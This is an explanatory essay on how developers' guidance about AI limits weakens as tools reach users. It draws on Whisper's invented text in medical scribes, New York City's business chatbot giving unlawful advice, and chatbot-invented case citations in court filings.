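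Nabla replied that it did not use Whisper as OpenAI had released it, but had spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical recordings, partly to suppress invented text. *Assessing the reliability of Nabla’s speech-to-text engine* (Raison and Humeau) reports that the company's model invented no text on the 187 clips from the study. This is limited evidence of reliability, because researchers had picked those clips because Whisper had failed on them, and OpenAI's own update had already fixed most of them. A model could pass this test and still invent text elsewhere. But Nabla had done at least some of the testing and adaptation that OpenAI's model card calls for.

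### Medical transcription now

OpenAI's advice against high-risk uses is still on the model card, and people downloaded that version of Whisper about 7.8 million times in one recent month. The model also still invents text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a closely related version wrote something for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

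In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues believed that only OpenAI had this problem, because five other companies' products invented nothing comparable on the same 187 clips. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favoured its rivals. More recent models from other developers clearly have the problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. A consultation is mostly speech, so none of these percentages measures how often a medical note will contain invented text.

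The best recent evidence on transcription tools comes from Ontario, which has approved 20 "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Its auditor general, Shelley Spence, reviewed how the government had tested them with simulated conversations. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine of the 20 fabricated information and suggested steps nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* adds that some also missed key details about patients' mental health. A doctor skimming a fluent note would probably find those omissions the hardest errors to spot.

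These errors may have arisen when the software summarised the conversation, not when it transcribed it, and nothing in the reports links them to Whisper. But the province approved all 20 products, which a clinic could reasonably take to mean that somebody had checked them properly. Spence told reporters that nobody had, according to the Canadian broadcaster CJME.

### How the limit on Whisper got lost

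A company that builds a product on someone else's model decides how much of the original guidance to pass on. The guidance for Whisper became weaker as the model moved from OpenAI towards the patient.

| Stage | Guidance there |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model card | Not recommended for high-risk domains; may invent text; test it in the setting first |
| Microsoft's catalogue | Use "with caution in high-risk domains"; may repeat itself |
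| NVIDIA's catalogue | "Ready for commercial use"; output may be inaccurate or offensive |
| Nabla's product in 2024 | The clinician must edit and approve the note |
| The patient's record | Possibly none |

Microsoft and NVIDIA both offer copies of Whisper to developers. According to the page, ChatGPT wrote the description in Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large*. It weakened OpenAI's recommendation against high-risk uses to a call for caution and did not mention that Whisper can invent text. OpenAI doubted that the cost of transcription was what limited surveillance projects, but ChatGPT reversed this, writing that cost "may limit" their expansion. Microsoft tells readers to review the original card, which contains the actual limits, before using the model.

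NVIDIA's *whisper-large-v3* does not summarize the limits. It has a disclaimer that would fit any AI model, makes the user responsible for any harm, and links to OpenAI's card. A developer who stops reading at "ready for commercial use" could build a medical product without learning that OpenAI had advised against it.

Nabla clearly knew about the problem, so the catalogues can't explain its decision. The guidance was most likely to get lost at the next step, between the company and the doctor. A doctor who is told only that she must approve each note will probably look for misspelt drug names. She would read the notes differently if she knew that the software could add a whole sentence during a pause, and that notes on patients who speak slowly need the most suspicion.

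The fault can also spread to models trained on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) names two, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper. Someone who downloads one of these might never think to read OpenAI's card. The ancestry section of Chae and colleagues' safety card would reveal this kind of inheritance.

Product makers shouldn't automatically copy the original warning, because it may no longer be true. If Nabla's training did stop the model from inventing text, OpenAI's warning about this would mislead Nabla's customers. A sensible rule would require a company to either pass on the warning or publish the test that justifies dropping it. Nabla's test on 187 clips was a start, but a hospital would want results from real consultations, including some with patients who have aphasia.

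The case doesn't fit neatly into a single category. OpenAI's guidance was clear about invented text but unclear about whether medical notes counted as high-risk. Nabla departed from that guidance knowingly and with some testing, much as a doctor might prescribe a drug off-label. For a doctor who knew only Nabla's product, OpenAI's guidance was effectively absent.

### New York's chatbot for businesses

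In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its official website, using Microsoft's AI service. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The page included a small warning that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content".

The following March, reporters asked the chatbot questions that a shopkeeper or landlord might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports answers stating that an employer could take a share of workers' tips, a shop could refuse cash, and a landlord could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

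Unlike in most of the other cases, the reporters used the chatbot within its scope, asking the kind of questions the city had built it to answer. Their tests prove that an official source gave false legal information, but not that any business acted on it. An employer who did would have taken her staff's tips, and might never have learned of the mistake.

The city kept the chatbot online and rewrote the warning within days. The city now called the chatbot "a beta product" and told visitors to double-check its answers through the links provided and not to use them "as legal or professional advice". But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

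The new warning could hardly have worked even if the chatbot's answers had been consistent with it. A café owner who asks whether she may keep part of the tips wants legal advice, whatever the page calls it. If she has to read the city's rules to check each answer, the chatbot saves her very little time. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to leave the chatbot online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

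The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by January 2026 visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed its cost, around half a million dollars, among possible savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended".

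The city's own publicity contradicted the guidance, and then the chatbot did too. Better wording could have done little about that. The city should have tested the chatbot on a few hundred common questions before launch and blocked the subjects it got wrong. It could also have shown the relevant page of its website, which had the correct rules, instead of a generated answer. By July, Mamdani's administration had begun to embrace other uses of AI, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

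### Invented cases in court

General chatbots can fluently write the case citations that lawyers use to support arguments, but they were not designed as databases of case law, and some of the decisions they cite do not exist. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which New York lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance".

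The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would spread widely enough to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

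The usual result is a warning, a fine or lost time for the judge's staff, but some cases had worse consequences. In one of Charlotin's entries, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on decisions that did not exist. In another, Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order. The entry lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on the false material.

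Lawyers had plenty of guidance on using AI. They were already responsible for whatever they signed, and the big AI suppliers' policies call for a professional to be involved in legal advice. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that managers at law firms must set clear policies on generative AI, and that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rule on certifying AI use but decided against it.

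The number of cases did not fall after the bar association's opinion. These are the US figures from Charlotin's database, as counted by Langham (2026) for the Maryland bar and by Vaquill:

| Year of decision | All US cases | Cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by late July | 361 by 12 October |

The opinion may still have helped. Far more lawyers were using AI in 2025 than in 2024, and judges had learned to look for fake citations, so the increase might have been even steeper without it.

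The number of decisions may have begun to fall in 2026. Charlotin's worldwide count went from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. But some decisions take a long time to reach the database, and late additions could still erase much of the apparent fall. The database's total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions must date from before the fourth quarter. Last December, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712, but subtracting this year's cases from the current total leaves 944 for the same period.

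Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Clio sells software to law firms, and its *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts the rate at about one documented example per 41,000 US court cases. The rate counts only the fakes somebody caught, and its denominator includes millions of cases in which nobody used AI, so it doesn't measure the risk of drafting a filing with a chatbot.

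In most of these failures, lawyers ignored existing guidance. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes the clearest example, a Delaware ruling of 13 November 2026. A lawyer learned that quotations in a brief were false and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and this lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

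But lawyers account for only 587 of the 1,492 US cases that Vaquill counted in October. In 885, the person was representing themselves, and the bar association's opinion was not written for them. Courts publish guides for such people, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that those guides don't mention AI or invented citations.

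### Do better models make guidance obsolete?

Charlotin attributes the recent fall mainly to better models and tools. If this is right, they may have done more in a year than all the warnings since *Mata*. Whisper also improved a lot within months of the 2023 tests. One could reasonably ask why anyone should spend time listing limits that the next version will remove.

Measurements only partly support this argument. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 invented or garbled 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than earlier models. At that rate, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.9343^10), if the errors are independent.

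GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and paid versions may do better than free ones. But people who can't afford a lawyer are the most likely to use the free version, so a limitation that no longer matters to a large firm may still matter a great deal to them.

An often-cited study found that research tools made for lawyers gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls that study outdated and says today's tools are much better. But Charlotin's database has several decisions from April 2026 in which lawyers had used one of these tools, LexisNexis or CoCounsel, and submitted cases that didn't exist.

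The total number of errors also depends on how much people use the tools. If the error rate halves but the number of AI-drafted briefs triples, courts will receive 50% more errors than before. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives an idea of the scale in science. It audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented.

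The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to find out that it has been misdescribed, as happened in Delaware.

A better model is a good reason to update guidance, and sometimes to delete some of it. If tests show that a new version of Whisper no longer inserts text during pauses, its supplier should drop the warning about it, because readers will take the other warnings less seriously if one is clearly out of date. Someone first has to run those tests and publish the results.

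### Were the users simply negligent?

Another objection is that the users had been warned and should have checked, which is largely right for lawyers. Checking that a case exists takes a few minutes, they have access to the databases, and their clients pay them to do it. Courts have also been lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. The Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty on one lawyer and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

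The objection is much weaker if the user could not check. Doctors using Nabla had no recording to compare with the note. People representing themselves often can't read the decisions they cite, because many are available only in expensive databases. Calling either group negligent would be unfair, because the supplier or the legal system had made checking impossible.

Even people who can check a tool's output tend to stop doing so. *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine and Acting on Them*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, warns that people get used to a system and their reviews become perfunctory. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that checking can use up the time the tool was supposed to save. Court cases invented by chatbots are especially easy to accept because they often favour the person who asked,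 as the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* observes.

Even if a user is at fault, the supplier can do more than repeat a general warning, which often had little effect in experiments. A chatbot could look up each case before displaying it. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web, it caught every non-existent case in their test and 97% of cases with the wrong name. It caught 84% of misrepresented cases, but only 18% of wrong page references, mostly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.
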